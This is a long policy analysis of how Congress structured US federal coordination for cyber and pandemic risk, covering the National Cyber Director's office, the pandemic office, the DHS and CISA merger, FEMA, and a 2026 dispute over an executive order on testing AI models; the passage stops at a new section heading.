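The White House can eliminate its own posts and units with a memo, as it did with the cyber coordinator and the health security directorate in 2018. Congress later gave each field an office that only another law can abolish: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), created on January 1, 2021, and the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (the pandemic office), created on December 29, 2022.

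By law, the cyber and pandemic offices both belong to the Executive Office of the President, and each has a director who is the president's principal adviser on the subject and coordinates departments without commanding them. But when the Senate confirmed the third National Cyber Director in August 2025, the pandemic office had no staff.

### Why Congress wanted a cyber director

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) found that it was still unclear, two years after Trump's 2018 cyber strategy, which official was responsible for carrying out the strategy and holding agencies to account. GAO counted 23 federal entities with cyber roles, from writing policy to investigating attacks. It recommended that Congress consider a law to put one White House official in charge. The Solarium Commission had made much the same recommendation six months earlier.

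Some experts opposed the law. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded a technology policy group, called the new post "a huge overreaction" to John Bolton's abolition of the old one, according to The Washington Times (2021). He said Joe Biden's transition team had asked Congress not to create it because Biden planned to appoint a deputy national security adviser for cyber instead. Biden did appoint one, so the first director took office with a rival already in place.

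The commission's side replied that presidents could not be relied on to keep such a post. Costello and Montgomery (2021), in *How the National Cyber Director Position Is Going to Work*, wrote that the importance of the White House cyber job had varied between administrations, and that some had declined to fill it. They compared the new office to the White House science office, which Congress established in 1976, a few years after Richard Nixon abolished his science advisory committee.

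### What the law gives the director and what it withholds

Under the U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* section, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the director at any time. The director advises the president, monitors how well departments carry out the national cyber strategy, and recommends changes to their organization, staffing and spending. The director also leads planning for major cyberattacks, makes sure agencies practice the plans, and reports to Congress every year.

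The director reviews departments' annual budget proposals and advises department heads whether the proposals fit the strategy, but a secretary who disagrees can send the proposal on unchanged. This power is weaker than the "policy and budgetary authority to reach across government" that Representative Jim Langevin, who championed the office, had described in a remark quoted by Frazier.

The law's limit of 75 staff applies only to people the director hires outside the normal federal rules on hiring and pay. Others can join under the ordinary rules or come on loan from agencies for up to three years. Trump's latest budget provides for 85 full-time employees.

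The last part of the law limits the director's powers and leaves every department head's authority unchanged. The director may not direct or interfere with criminal or national security investigations, military operations, diplomacy or intelligence activities, which make up most of the government's work against foreign hackers. The director also may not change how information is classified. If the FBI and the NSA are pursuing the same intruder in conflicting ways, the director can raise the problem with them or with the president but can't make either agency stop.

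Costello and Montgomery, replying for the commission's staff, said this was intentional. Congress usually avoids telling presidents how to use their advisers, and the most powerful White House staff, the chief of staff and the national security adviser, get their influence from custom and closeness to the president. They expected Biden to strengthen the director through executive orders. The director was originally meant to run the Cyber Response Group, as the old coordinator had, but they thought a shared role was more likely now that Biden had a new deputy adviser.

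DeBacker (2021), in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, explains that the president does not have to nominate a director when the post is vacant, and can ignore the director's advice or ask someone else. But because the Senate confirms the director, the president can delegate presidential powers to the post, which was not possible with the earlier coordinators. DeBacker's examples of such powers include requiring companies to report foreign cyberattacks and using the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilizing industry, to demand information from them. A president could therefore make the office much stronger without asking Congress for anything.

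The lawyers also disagreed about whether the Freedom of Information Act applied to the office. DeBacker thought the office was exempt because it lacked independent power. Costello and Montgomery thought the act did apply, although its exemptions would cover much of the office's work. The question came up in practice in 2026, when ONCD declined to release documents about the AI testing framework.

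### The office under Biden

Chris Inglis, a former Solarium commissioner, was ONCD's first director. By August 2022 the office had about 55 employees (GAO 2022). One of his deputies also served in the Office of Management and Budget as the government's chief information security officer. That gave ONCD a senior official inside the office that assembles the president's budget, which probably helped it more than the right to send advice to secretaries.

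Inglis resigned in February 2023. The next month the White House issued a national cybersecurity strategy whose five pillars included protecting critical infrastructure and disrupting attackers. GAO thought the goals were a good foundation but the strategy was still incomplete. In July the White House published an implementation plan that named a responsible agency and a deadline for each task, so outsiders could check which agencies were late.

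The office had no confirmed leader during this time. GAO (2023) warned that an acting official was still leading the office in July, and the Senate did not confirm Harry Coker, a former executive director of the NSA, until December.

In 2024 GAO criticized the strategy and plan for lacking measures of results or costs. ONCD could report how many tasks agencies had finished, but not whether federal networks had become harder to break into or how much the work had cost. When GAO wrote to ONCD in 2025, three of GAO's priority recommendations to the office were still open.

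Dividing the work with the NSC was difficult. The NSC staff was supposed to set policy, and the director to see that departments carried it out. But Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber, was close to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and could get quick agreement for her projects. Coker had less influence, Montgomery told The Record in *White House cyber director's office set for more power under Trump*. Montgomery, who had described this weakness with Costello in 2021, did not blame Coker and thought the role would have grown slowly under Kamala Harris.

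The boundary with CISA was clearer. CISA ran day-to-day defense across the government, and the director worked on plans and strategy. Costello and Montgomery hoped the director would also be an ally for CISA, which has trouble persuading departments to cooperate when their own interests differ. But an ally in the White House can't do much, even through budget review, about cuts that the president wants. At the confirmation hearing for Coker's successor, Senator Elissa Slotkin predicted that the new director would oversee "the single biggest cut in federal cybersecurity dollars", according to CyberScoop, a trade publication.

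By August 2025, even ONCD's supporters were disappointed. *National security group urges new cyber director to take charge* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that Montgomery and Fixler (2025) acknowledged the office "has not performed up to expectations", above all in making federal cyber policy coherent. Montgomery and Fixler also warned that the government was not ready for a major attack and that ONCD should fix this. Congress had told ONCD to plan for such an attack more than four years earlier.

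### Sean Cairncross takes over

Trump chose Sean Cairncross, a former Republican National Committee executive, for the post, and the Senate confirmed him by 59 votes to 35. Cairncross told senators that he had no technical background in cybersecurity but had dealt with attacks as a user, because hackers had targeted organizations he worked for. Inglis endorsed him despite his lack of technical background.

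Conditions looked better for Cairncross than they had for Coker. Neuberger's post was gone and the NSC staff had shrunk, and experts expected ONCD to gain power as a result. Cairncross's office wrote the seven-page national cyber strategy that Trump released in March 2026. In mid-April, according to CyberScoop (2026), congressional staff were still waiting for guidance on how agencies should carry it out.

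ONCD also began working on AI before most of the administration took an interest in it. In February, Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026) reported that the office was working with the White House science office to build security into American AI systems.

### The Mythos episode, April to June 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. Congress had created the post of cyber director for problems like this one, which involved banks, power companies, intelligence agencies and software makers at once.

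In mid-April Cairncross said that his office was in touch with AI companies and that more executive orders were coming, according to Nextgov's *Expect more cybersecurity executive orders soon, national cyber director says* (2026). *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent, the treasury secretary, thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect the financial system and other infrastructure, and that the two men disagreed about where each one's responsibilities ended. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to Bessent's concerns, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

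In early May the administration considered vetting AI models before release but backed away within days. A lobbyist complained that "there is no clarity". Cairncross proposed a center for evaluating models under the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lawfare, a national security law site.

A draft order was ready by May 21. According to sources cited in The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, it would have given ONCD 60 days to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework for releasing the most capable models. Sacks reportedly persuaded Trump to call off the signing by arguing that the companies were already cooperating and that the order might cause the United States to lose its narrow lead over China. Frazier notes that neither Cairncross nor Bessent had any warning.

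Trump signed a revised order on June 2. Matthew Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, found that it cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 but otherwise kept much of the earlier structure. However, the revision gave responsibility for the framework to Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and reduced the ONCD director's role to being consulted.

Less than two weeks after the signing, the government reversed itself, using Commerce's export controls to cut off access to Mythos worldwide and barring OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), officials had lifted both restrictions by the end of June. Cairncross held technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders that summer, after Commerce had acted.

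Frazier argues that the office failed. Congress created it to make someone in the White House responsible for cyber risks that crossed departments, yet a Cabinet secretary with no cyber mandate beyond finance moved the response forward. The results were also incoherent. Within about six weeks, the administration canceled an order, signed a milder one, imposed a ban far stricter than either, and then dropped the ban.

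In the office's defense, Horizon found that ONCD had reportedly led much of the work on the order, while the NSC's cyber staff were not central to it. The office had therefore prevailed over the NSC staff, as it had failed to do under Biden. It produced a draft less than two months after the Mythos announcement, even though its staff was small and losing some of its AI specialists. The May collapse was Trump's decision, and no adviser could have overruled him. The reports that Cairncross was slow come from anonymous officials in the middle of a turf fight. Trump thought the May draft went too far, so Cairncross's caution may have been closer to the president's view than Bessent's urgency was.

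Both accounts are probably accurate, because they describe different work. ONCD wrote much of the order but ended up without the lead on any part of it. Drafting is useful staff work, but a coordinator should be judged by whether departments accept its decisions, and Bessent did not accept ONCD's. Cairncross also had no power comparable to Commerce's export controls, the only power that stopped a model.

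The office did regain some influence. By September it was responsible for the framework's documents. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reported that Cairncross was publicly explaining the administration's plans in June.

Cairncross's departure became public on November 19. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, described it as amicable and reported that he did not want to serve two more years, but Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, wrote that Stephen Miller, a senior White House aide, had reportedly pushed him out for lacking the credentials. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director during a series of technology outages that had grounded flights nationwide and disrupted the NSA's classified network. Officials said they saw no sign of a coordinated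 attack.

Senate confirmation gives the director some standing, but Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so the requirement could leave the post without a permanent holder for a long time. Cairncross reportedly timed his exit so that Republicans could confirm a successor before then.

### The pandemic office

The U.S. Code lets the president appoint the director of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy without Senate confirmation. The director may hire up to 25 employees, in addition to consultants and people on loan.

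Some of the pandemic director's duties go further than the cyber director's. The pandemic director gives departments "strategic direction", provides leadership on the National Biodefense Strategy and sits on the National Security Council. The office also oversees the reports that agencies write after exercises and outbreaks, and must make sure, as far as feasible, that agencies act on the findings. Nobody had done this for the 74 joint exercises agencies held between 2009 and 2019.

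The director has little power to carry out these duties. The law gives the director no right to review departments' budgets, and it authorizes departments to give the director information but does not require them to.

The White House opened the office in the summer of 2023, under Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general. His deputy, Nikki Romanik, says in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* that the office led the domestic response to mpox, Marburg virus and bird flu and produced a playbook for responding to outbreaks. It also surveyed all government spending on vaccines, drugs and tests for outbreaks, and Romanik credits the survey with helping to shift research toward threats such as bird flu. Romanik was defending her own record, and none of those outbreaks put the office under anything like the pressure of COVID-19. But the survey was the kind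 of work that the biodefense steering committee had attempted with less success.

The office had 15 employees at its peak, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, and "more than 20 experts", according to Romanik. Time counted 18 in January 2025, more than half of whom were about to leave with Biden. The Trump administration inherited six, and the last of them had left by the end of June.

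Many news reports named Gerald Parker as the office's new head in early 2025. According to Romanik, he never held that post and instead worked for the NSC as its senior director for biosecurity. Raj Panjabi, who had run health security at the NSC under Biden, told CNN that moving pandemic policy there had some advantages, because the NSC has a strong process for making policy and it was good to have one person in one office. But after Parker resigned in July, neither the office nor the NSC had a senior official for pandemics.

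The pandemic office stayed empty for about a year. During that time the United States had a record measles outbreak, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had an Ebola outbreak that was on course to become the largest ever recorded. The White House also missed its own deadlines for new rules on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. A former official told NOTUS that the people responsible kept leaving.

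In early July 2026 the White House put Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official on loan from the health department, in charge of the office. She had no staff. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, returned to the NSC at about the same time. Former officials praised both but doubted that two people could do the job. The White House replied that three of its policy councils were jointly handling pandemic preparedness. On July 16 American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, requested records on the office's leadership and planning.

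### What the laws could not protect

Neither law sets a minimum number of staff, so a president who hires nobody for the pandemic office stays within its limit of 25. Romanik argues that the administration was breaking a legal obligation to maintain the office. The law plainly calls for a director, but it sets no deadline for appointing one. DeBacker argues that a president need not fill a vacancy in the cyber post, and that reasoning would probably apply here too.

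It is also unclear who could sue. When Nixon tried to close the Office of Economic Opportunity in 1973, grant recipients stood to lose money. The pandemic office gives out no grants, and the people it might have protected can't show which outbreak it would have stopped. Congress could hold hearings. The law required a report to two of its committees by late June 2026, but the office had no one to write it at that time.

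The office's knowledge could be lost just as easily. The outgoing staff handed the playbook to the NSC in 2025. A former official believed the new team had consulted it but did not know whether anyone was following it.

The law kept the office in existence. Trump could therefore revive it in July 2026 by assigning one person, without an executive order or a vote in Congress, and Brenner took over a post that already had defined duties and a seat on the NSC. The NSC's health security directorate had less left after it was abolished. Still, the office existed only in name for a year, and the lost preparation was a serious setback.

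The cyber office fared better under the same president. The most obvious legal difference is that its director needs Senate confirmation. Nominees have to appear before senators, which gives the senators some interest in the post. Confirmation can't be the whole explanation, because the State Department's cyber ambassador also needs it, and Trump had not nominated anyone for that job by October 2025.

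Politics probably mattered at least as much. Cybersecurity has never divided the parties much, while the White House criticized Biden's "prolonged lockdowns and vaccine mandates" in its statement to NOTUS about the pandemic office. The cyber office also had former Solarium members and staff to lobby for it, and its rivals at the NSC had lost influence. Two offices are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

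### How the two offices did

| | National Cyber Director | Pandemic office |
|---|---|---|
| Did it settle who decides? | No; the NSC under Biden and Treasury in 2026 had more influence | No public example |
| Did it measurably change what agencies did? | Partly: public tasks with deadlines, but no measure of results | Somewhat, by its deputy director's account: research shifted toward bird flu |
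| Did it work in an emergency? | Mixed: it reportedly drafted much of the Mythos order, but others made the main decisions | Active in the outbreaks of 2023 and 2024, empty in those of 2025 |
| Did it survive a change of president? | Yes, with staff and a confirmed director until November 2026 | In law only; no staff for about a year, then one official |

### Stronger designs

Congress has given other White House offices more power. The director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy reviews departments' budget requests for drug programs and certifies in writing whether they are adequate to carry out the national drug strategy. A refusal to certify puts a department's choice on record and forces someone senior to deal with it, while the cyber director's private advice does neither. A refusal does not move money by itself, because the president decides what to request and Congress decides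 what to spend. This power helps the drug director most in a dispute with a department whose secretary lacks the president's support.

The Director of National Intelligence, whose office is outside the White House, has more control over budgets. Under the U.S. Code, the director gives departments guidance before they write their intelligence budgets, then draws up a single intelligence budget from their proposals. This works partly because intelligence spending has its own program and accounts. Cyber and biodefense spending is scattered through programs that also serve other purposes, as the 2019 biodefense inventory showed. A law that gave the cyber director the same power would first have to define what counted as cyber spending.

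Frazier would model the cyber director on the US Trade Representative. The State Department led trade negotiations until 1962, when Congress, worried that foreign policy was steering trade decisions, created a special representative in the Executive Office. Jimmy Carter expanded the job, and by the end of the 1970s the law gave the representative "primary responsibility" for developing trade policy and coordinating how the government carries it out. Frazier wants the law to use the same words for the cyber director, and to give the director lead responsibility for responding to new cyber risks and more say over cyber spending.

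The wording would help in disputes among White House staff, where a deputy national security adviser could no longer claim equal standing. It would have helped less with Bessent, because no statute can make a president listen to one adviser over another. The law also gives the trade representative a distinct job as the country's chief trade negotiator, so foreign governments have to deal with that office and other departments have to go through it.

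ONCD nearly had such a task in May 2026, when the draft order would have given it the testing framework. If it had kept that role, AI developers would have had a reason to come to the director first. However, an office that runs programs also competes with the departments it coordinates. Costello and Montgomery warned in 2021 that one more federal body courting the same companies would only frustrate those companies. That objection is weak for the testing framework, because the signed order divided the job among three agencies and gave developers more offices to deal with.

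## Merging scattered units into one agency

A merger moves units out of their departments and puts them under one head, who can reassign staff and settle disputes without persuading a Cabinet secretary. Coordinators, committees and White House offices leave the units where they are. A merger generally needs an act of Congress.

Congress merged much of the government's civilian cyber defense in 2002, as a small part of the largest federal reorganization in half a century, but it has never done the same for biodefense.

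### The five transfers of 2002

George W. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act in November 2002. The U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2010) still lists the cyber and infrastructure units that the act moved into the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

| Previous home | What moved | Its work |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | National Infrastructure Protection Center | Warning of attacks on infrastructure |
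| Defense | National Communications System | Keeping government communications working in a crisis |
| Commerce | Critical Infrastructure Assurance Office | Helping agencies and companies plan their protection |
| Energy | National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center, and the energy security and assurance program | Modeling how failures spread; protecting energy supplies |
| General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing | Federal Computer Incident Response Center | Helping civilian agencies deal with intrusions |

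Each unit's staff, assets and liabilities moved with it. But Congress split the FBI's center and left its Computer Investigations and Operations Section in the bureau. There is a good case for this split, because investigators have to preserve evidence for a trial, while a hospital under attack mainly wants its computers back. Still, the people who warned companies about an attack and the people who investigated it had worked in one FBI center, and the split put them in different departments.

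The NSA stayed in the Defense Department. Congress told the new department to obtain whatever information it needed from other agencies. It allowed the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and others to lend analysts but did not require them to.

### From directorate to agency

The transferred units first joined a directorate that combined intelligence analysis with infrastructure protection. In 2007 Congress replaced that directorate with two offices. Cybersecurity ended up in the National Protection and Programs Directorate, a part of the department's headquarters that eventually also held the guards for federal buildings and an office for fingerprints and other biometric records.

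A headquarters directorate normally supports the secretary, but this one ran operations, including a center that handled cyber incidents. A Department of Homeland Security plan proposed making it an operational component, like the Coast Guard. The planners argued that this would sharpen the directorate's focus and improve coordination between closely linked kinds of work. Congress had to authorize the change.

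The *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018* turned the Department of Homeland Security's National Protection and Programs Directorate into an agency, CISA, whose name described its work. The undersecretary in charge could stay on as director, and the agency got three divisions, for cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications. The Office of Biometric Identity Management moved elsewhere in the department, and the secretary was to decide where to move the Federal Protective Service, which guards federal buildings, after a GAO review.

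The agency's legal powers hardly changed. Congress wrote that the act gave the secretary no new regulatory or enforcement authority and took none from any other agency. The act also authorized no additional money. The director still reported to the secretary, and private infrastructure operators would get CISA's technical help only if they asked.

Congress later gave the agency stronger powers in the defense bill that created the National Cyber Director. In September 2026 the agency was finalizing a regulation on cyber incident reporting, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). Having a single civilian agency probably made these powers easier to assign, although Congress could have given them to the old directorate. The agency's power to issue binding orders to other civilian agencies predates the 2018 act.

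### What the larger merger cost

The cyber units were a tiny part of a department that combined 22 agencies and nearly a quarter of a million employees. In 2003 GAO put the department's creation on its list of high-risk federal activities, partly because of the "sheer size of the undertaking". Several of the agencies also had major management problems before they joined.

In 2013, GAO narrowed the listing to staffing, purchasing, finance and computer systems, after what it considered great progress in turning the agencies into one department. The department met three of the five criteria for leaving the list in 2021, and GAO narrowed the listing again in 2023, to finance and information technology, according to FedScoop. By then the department had moved the Coast Guard to a new financial system, but FEMA and the immigration enforcement agency were still waiting for theirs. The listing remained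 as of GAO's 2025 testimony.

The Department of Homeland Security took about ten years to become a working department, and its accounts were still not in order more than 20 years after the merger. Some of these problems came with the agencies, but integrating 22 of them took up time that managers could have spent on the department's work.

The merger also made it harder for agencies to carry out their older duties. Bush first opposed a Department of Homeland Security, then proposed one far larger than anyone else had suggested. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) argues that he changed course because he did not want to lose a major fight in Congress and because the merger served domestic goals unrelated to security. The White House promised that the department would need no extra money. Agencies that took on security duties without a larger budget had to take resources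 from their other work, such as environmental protection.

Cohen and colleagues support this with the promise itself and with the administration's willingness to include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. But they concede that historians will have to settle how far Bush and his advisers intended the result. They also conclude that the merger hurt some duties that clearly concerned security.

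Cuéllar (2007) reports in *Running Aground* that the share of the Department of Homeland Security's resources going to work other than homeland security fell from 40 percent in 2003 to 10 percent in 2006, while the department's regular budget stayed nearly flat. He also reports that yearly Coast Guard spending on environmental protection fell from more than $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005.

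These numbers should be read with some caution. *The Two Faces of DHS*, an essay on the department's two missions, points out that the government had no authorized definition of homeland security, so agencies may have relabeled some work. The Coast Guard's shift also began before its transfer. It took on new security patrols after the September 11 attacks, and the hours its boats and aircraft spent on environmental protection had already dropped 64 percent while the move was under way. Cuéllar's stronger claim is that the merger made the shift permanent, because the Coast Guard's new superiors knew the public would judge them on terrorism. Congress had anticipated this and written protections for the older missions into the act, but those protections left the secretary free to change the Coast Guard's priorities.

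CISA's predecessors had less to lose in this way because security was already their job, but they still had to compete with airport screening and border enforcement for the homeland security secretary's attention.

### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

The best-known argument about the merger concerns FEMA, the disaster response agency. FEMA was itself created by a merger under Jimmy Carter, which *The Disaster after 9/11* (Perrow, 2006) describes as small. It was independent until it joined the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. Two years later, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than 1,000 people, and the federal response was slow and confused.

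Critics, including Michael Brown, FEMA's director at the time, blamed the agency's poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 on its merger into the Department of Homeland Security. They said FEMA had lost its direct line to the president and some of its disaster preparedness work, and that the department focused more on terrorism than on storms. Defenders of the merger could answer that FEMA had also performed badly as an independent agency, after Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

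The Coast Guard complicates the critics' case. It belonged to the same department and rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans, according to a newspaper report that Cuéllar cites. But the Coast Guard had moved into the department whole, with its own boats, aircraft and commanders, while FEMA is a small agency that works mostly through other organizations and depends more on its standing with them. A merger probably does more harm to an agency like FEMA, and CISA also works mainly through others.

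Congress kept FEMA in the department in 2006, but gave it back its preparedness work and limited the secretary's power to take functions away. The merger also had an unplanned benefit. States with members on FEMA's oversight committees had received more disaster money before the merger, but *The Political Economy of FEMA* found that this advantage disappeared between the merger and Katrina. States that mattered politically to the president still got more disaster declarations. The Mercatus Center, which published the study, attributes the lost committee advantage to the extra layers of bureaucracy and overlapping oversight above FEMA. Critics blame the same layers for slowing the agency down.

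Disaster recovery is still divided. In 2025 GAO added federal disaster assistance to its high-risk list, citing in part a "fragmented federal approach" to recovery.

### CISA under Trump, 2025 and 2026

CISA lost about a third of its staff after Donald Trump returned to office, and it has had no Senate-confirmed director in his second term. Trump had resented the agency since it helped debunk his claims that the 2020 election was rigged, according to *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026).

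His first nominee, Sean Plankey, had a hearing in July 2025, but the Senate left for the year without voting on him (Government Executive, *Senate adjourns without confirming CISA director*, 2025). Plankey withdrew in 2026. Nick Andersen has been acting director since February.

In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer of the data analytics company Palantir. At his hearing LoSapio compared CISA to the 911 emergency line and promised senators an analysis of its gaps. According to Geller (2026), in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*, he gave only general answers about how he would restore the agency's abilities. He also denied that a mob had attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on his nomination, which would slow a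 vote. The holds would make it harder to confirm him before Democrats take over the Senate in January, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*.

The agency has begun to rebuild. In September it had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance, and Andersen was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). But some experienced people had left, including the head of its infrastructure security division, who moved to the White House cyber office in June (DiMolfetta 2026, *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*).

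The June order gave CISA new AI work, including part of the classified benchmark, though its older work also needed attention. In 2025 GAO found that CISA had not assessed the effectiveness of its methods for sharing threat information with infrastructure operators. CISA also lacked guidance for the agencies that oversee each sector on how to update their plans.

### One decision can weaken the whole agency

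When one agency does most of a job, anyone who controls its budget, staffing or leadership can weaken all of it at once. Trump was angry about CISA's work on elections, but the staff cuts and the vacant director's post also affected people who protect water systems and hospitals.

Merging units into one department can expose cybersecurity to disputes over the department's other work. In early 2026 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapse in a dispute over immigration policy. Disaster response, cybersecurity and the Coast Guard all lost their funding together, according to The Daily Signal's *Amid Shutdown, 5 Major Homeland Security Responsibilities Are Unfunded*. The department also suspended FEMA programs unrelated to disasters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Has Few Good Options for Homeland Cuts* (2026). Former officials told the outlet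 that the suspension was meant to pressure Democrats. The FBI's cyber investigators had stayed outside the merger, and their department was not part of the dispute.

In March, while the shutdown continued, Trump replaced the homeland security secretary. According to MeriTalk, senators hardly mentioned CISA at the confirmation hearing for his successor, Markwayne Mullin. This is understandable, since the fight was over immigration, but it shows how little attention a small agency can expect inside a department with much larger concerns.

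Supporters of merging usually reply that presidents cut scattered units too, and fewer people notice. Events in 2025 support this. The losses at the State Department's cyber bureau, the intelligence director's cyber center and the pandemic office got much less attention than those at CISA. Reporters could count CISA's losses, and senators could raise them in a hearing. A House committee also supported a much smaller cut to CISA's budget than the White House had proposed.

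Both arguments are sound, but they concern different dangers. Scattering units protects them against a dispute that affects only one department, like the shutdown. It protects them much less against a president who wants to shrink the whole field, because all the departments answer to that president. Visibility helps more in that case, and a merged agency is more visible.

Some conservatives want to undo the merger. Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, a plan written for the next Republican president, proposed moving CISA to the Department of Transportation and FEMA to either Transportation or Interior. This would separate CISA from disputes over immigration, but its new department would also have a main job other than cybersecurity.

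### Answers to the four questions

The merger put the units that moved under one decision-maker. CISA's director can set priorities for former Commerce and Pentagon offices without a White House meeting. But the merger did not settle who decides between CISA and the FBI or the NSA, and in 2018 Congress expressly preserved the powers of every other agency.

The merger changed some of what agencies did, though the evidence is more about CISA's orders and services than about the merger itself. The Department of Homeland Security as a whole has been slow to act on GAO's recommendations. It had 39 priority recommendations outstanding in May 2025 and had carried out five of them by July 2026, when GAO added enough new ones to bring the total back to 39.

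Results in emergencies were mixed. The Coast Guard did well in Hurricane Katrina, but FEMA did not. In the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020, CISA was able to order civilian agencies to act on the day the attack became public, but a private company had found the intruders.

CISA and its predecessors have lasted through four changes of president, longer than any White House cyber post. The agency kept its legal powers and most of its staff in the most recent change, but it has had only acting directors since.

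### What biodefense got instead

Congress also moved a few biological units into the Department of Homeland Security. The Plum Island Animal Disease Center, a laboratory for livestock diseases, came from the Department of Agriculture. Inspectors who check plants and animals at the border also came from Agriculture, according to the reorganization plan reproduced by CustomsMobile. The Centers for Disease Control, the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration stayed in the Department of Health and Human Services.

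The national medical stockpile and the teams of doctors and nurses who deploy to disasters both moved to the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. The stockpile returned to HHS in 2004 and the teams in 2007. Both need medical expertise, which HHS has. The five cyber defense units were easier to move because they did similar work and were marginal to their original agencies. Biodefense depends on people who mostly treat, study or regulate ordinary disease, and taking them out of HHS would weaken that work.

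### The proposal for a single biosecurity agency

A briefing paper from the Federation of American Scientists proposes a narrower merger that would create a federal agency for biosafety (preventing accidents), biosecurity (preventing misuse) and what the paper calls bioresponsibility. The agency would oversee risky biology, but the paper does not put it in charge of responding to outbreaks.

The idea comes from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, whose 11 members, including four sitting members of Congress, unanimously recommended a single dedicated body in April 2025. Section 6 of the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill introduced in 2026, would take a first step by requiring the White House to find gaps in the current system and opportunities for consolidation, and to write a plan. It would not create the agency.

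The federation argues that each existing program covers only the risks its own tools can reach:

- The safety guidelines of the National Institutes of Health apply to institutions with federal funding, so much private research falls outside them.
- The Federal Select Agent Program controls a fixed list of deadly pathogens, and researchers who use anything else may assume that they have no security problem.
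- The Bureau of Industry and Security can act only on risks that export controls fit.

A White House official who learns of a new danger, such as AI tools that help design pathogens, therefore has no single agency to call. The federation's main example is synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on screening those orders. The federation believes a dedicated agency would have had screening in place within 18 months.

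The paper sets seven requirements for any solution. The agency must identify dangers before choosing a tool, draw on several sectors without letting one dominate, and cover research from start to finish, whoever pays for it. It must also be able to create new rules and other instruments, test them before full use, see them through to implementation, and revise them regularly, as software developers do. The federation believes that meeting only some of these requirements would leave particular failures in place.

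These requirements are more useful than an organizational chart because Congress could apply them to an existing agency as well. They also show how much CISA lacked in 2018, when Congress gave it a new name without new powers or money. A biosecurity agency created the same way would not meet the fourth requirement.

The paper leaves the hardest questions to political negotiation: where the agency would sit, what powers it would have and what law would establish it. Those choices largely determine whether a merger works. An agency inside HHS might have to oversee research that its own department funds. An agency inside Homeland Security could lose its funding in the next immigration dispute. An independent agency would avoid both problems but would have no Cabinet secretary to argue for it.

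The 18-month estimate is also optimistic. It assumes an agency that is already staffed and working, and DHS needed about a decade to reach that point. A biosecurity agency would be far smaller and should be quicker to build, but it would still spend part of its first years moving people and systems, which would delay screening. Congress could require DNA companies to screen orders now and assign enforcement to an existing department.

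Moving programs into one agency could damage them too. The Centers for Disease Control and the Department of Agriculture run the select agent program jointly, and its inspectors benefit from working near people who handle the same pathogens. The congressional committees that oversee those departments would also have to give up authority, which they refused to do for cybersecurity.

The bill's study is a cheap way to test these objections, if it can be carried out. The White House would have to do it, and by July 2026 its pandemic office consisted of one official without staff.

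## Authority to give other agencies binding orders

Merging scattered units under one head still leaves every department running its own computers. In December 2014, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) some power over those computers without moving any staff, by letting its secretary issue binding operational directives to civilian agencies. CISA now writes the directives and tracks compliance. No coordinator, committee or White House office described so far could give another department such an order.

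### What the law allows

Under the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, the secretary of homeland security can issue directives on how agencies must report security incidents, how they must reduce urgent risks, and what else they must do to meet federal security policy. The secretary has to consult the White House budget office, which can revise or repeal a directive that departs from its policies. Directives also can't conflict with NIST's security standards.

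In December 2015, Congress added a faster tool, the emergency directive. If an agency's systems face a substantial threat, the secretary can order the agency's head to take "any lawful action" in operating a system, even one that a contractor runs. The secretary must use the least intrusive means and limit the order to the shortest practicable period.

CISA can set deadlines for other agencies, but enforcing them is mostly the job of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Senate report on the 2014 bill noted that OMB would continue to enforce security through its budget powers, according to GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020).

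### One software flaw, step by step

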